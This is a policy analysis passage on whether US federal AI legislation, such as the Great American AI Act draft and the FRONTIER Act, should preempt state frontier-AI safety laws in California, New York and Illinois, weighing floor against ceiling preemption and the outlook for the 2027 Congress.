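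The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Without an act of Congress, courts might not accept this as a reason to strike down state laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that sets conditions for pork sold in the state, although nearly all of it comes from other states.

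The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. It would have left in place state laws on how people use or sell AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the two are hard to separate, since a rule about chatbots might require a company to change how it trains a model. The sponsors said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

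The draft would have tightened some rules for developers and loosened others. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would have become 15 days, while licensed verifiers would have gone further than anything in California. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum one, so states could not respond to new dangers. The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft even as a basis for talks. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI also opposed the draft but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

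The FRONTIER Act of July moved in that direction. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would stop states from adding duties in only three areas, namely catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and would not affect child-protection laws. It would still displace the three frontier laws. Trahan's revisions of 19 November go further and would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. Under this "floor preemption", New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Companies and states would probably dispute which laws count as more protective, for instance when a state requires developers to publish more than federal officials think safe. The full text is not yet public.

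### One national rule or several

One argument for a single national rule is that a developer releases the same model in every state, so it has to follow the strictest version of each requirement or negotiate with several governments at once. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promotes the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Federal agencies also have classified knowledge of weapons and hostile countries that no state office can match. If California's law works as a national standard, as Brookings argues, California's legislature is making policy for voters in other states who didn't elect it.

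The patchwork of state laws has so far been a small problem for frontier safety, however. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills and 131 new laws in 2025, but those cover AI in general, and the three frontier laws are nearly the same. States have also run useful experiments. CSIS finds that the strictest proposals failed and the modest ones became law, and federal drafters then borrowed from them. Illinois's compulsory audits could provide similar evidence from 2028, unless Congress stops them first.

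A federal floor would let that experiment continue, and letting companies file the same paperwork with state and federal regulators would address much of their complaint. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with a suitable federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. A federal ceiling would be easier to defend if the law were strong and officials could update it. Anthropic's October draft met neither condition, since it would have displaced the state laws and allowed only Congress to tighten the replacement.

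### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers, which improves the prospects for strong duties and for a federal floor. They will still need some Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. His administration wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Passing a law will probably require a trade in which Republicans and companies accept audits or incident reports in return for some limit on state laws. Broadband Breakfast asks whether CCIA would accept a floor, since it might leave the industry with the patchwork of state laws it has now.

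Delay favors the states because, if Congress passes nothing, the three frontier laws remain in force and California may add its proposed baseline standards. Companies that want one national rule therefore have more reason to compromise than they had in June, and supporters of state laws have less reason to accept a federal limit on those laws.
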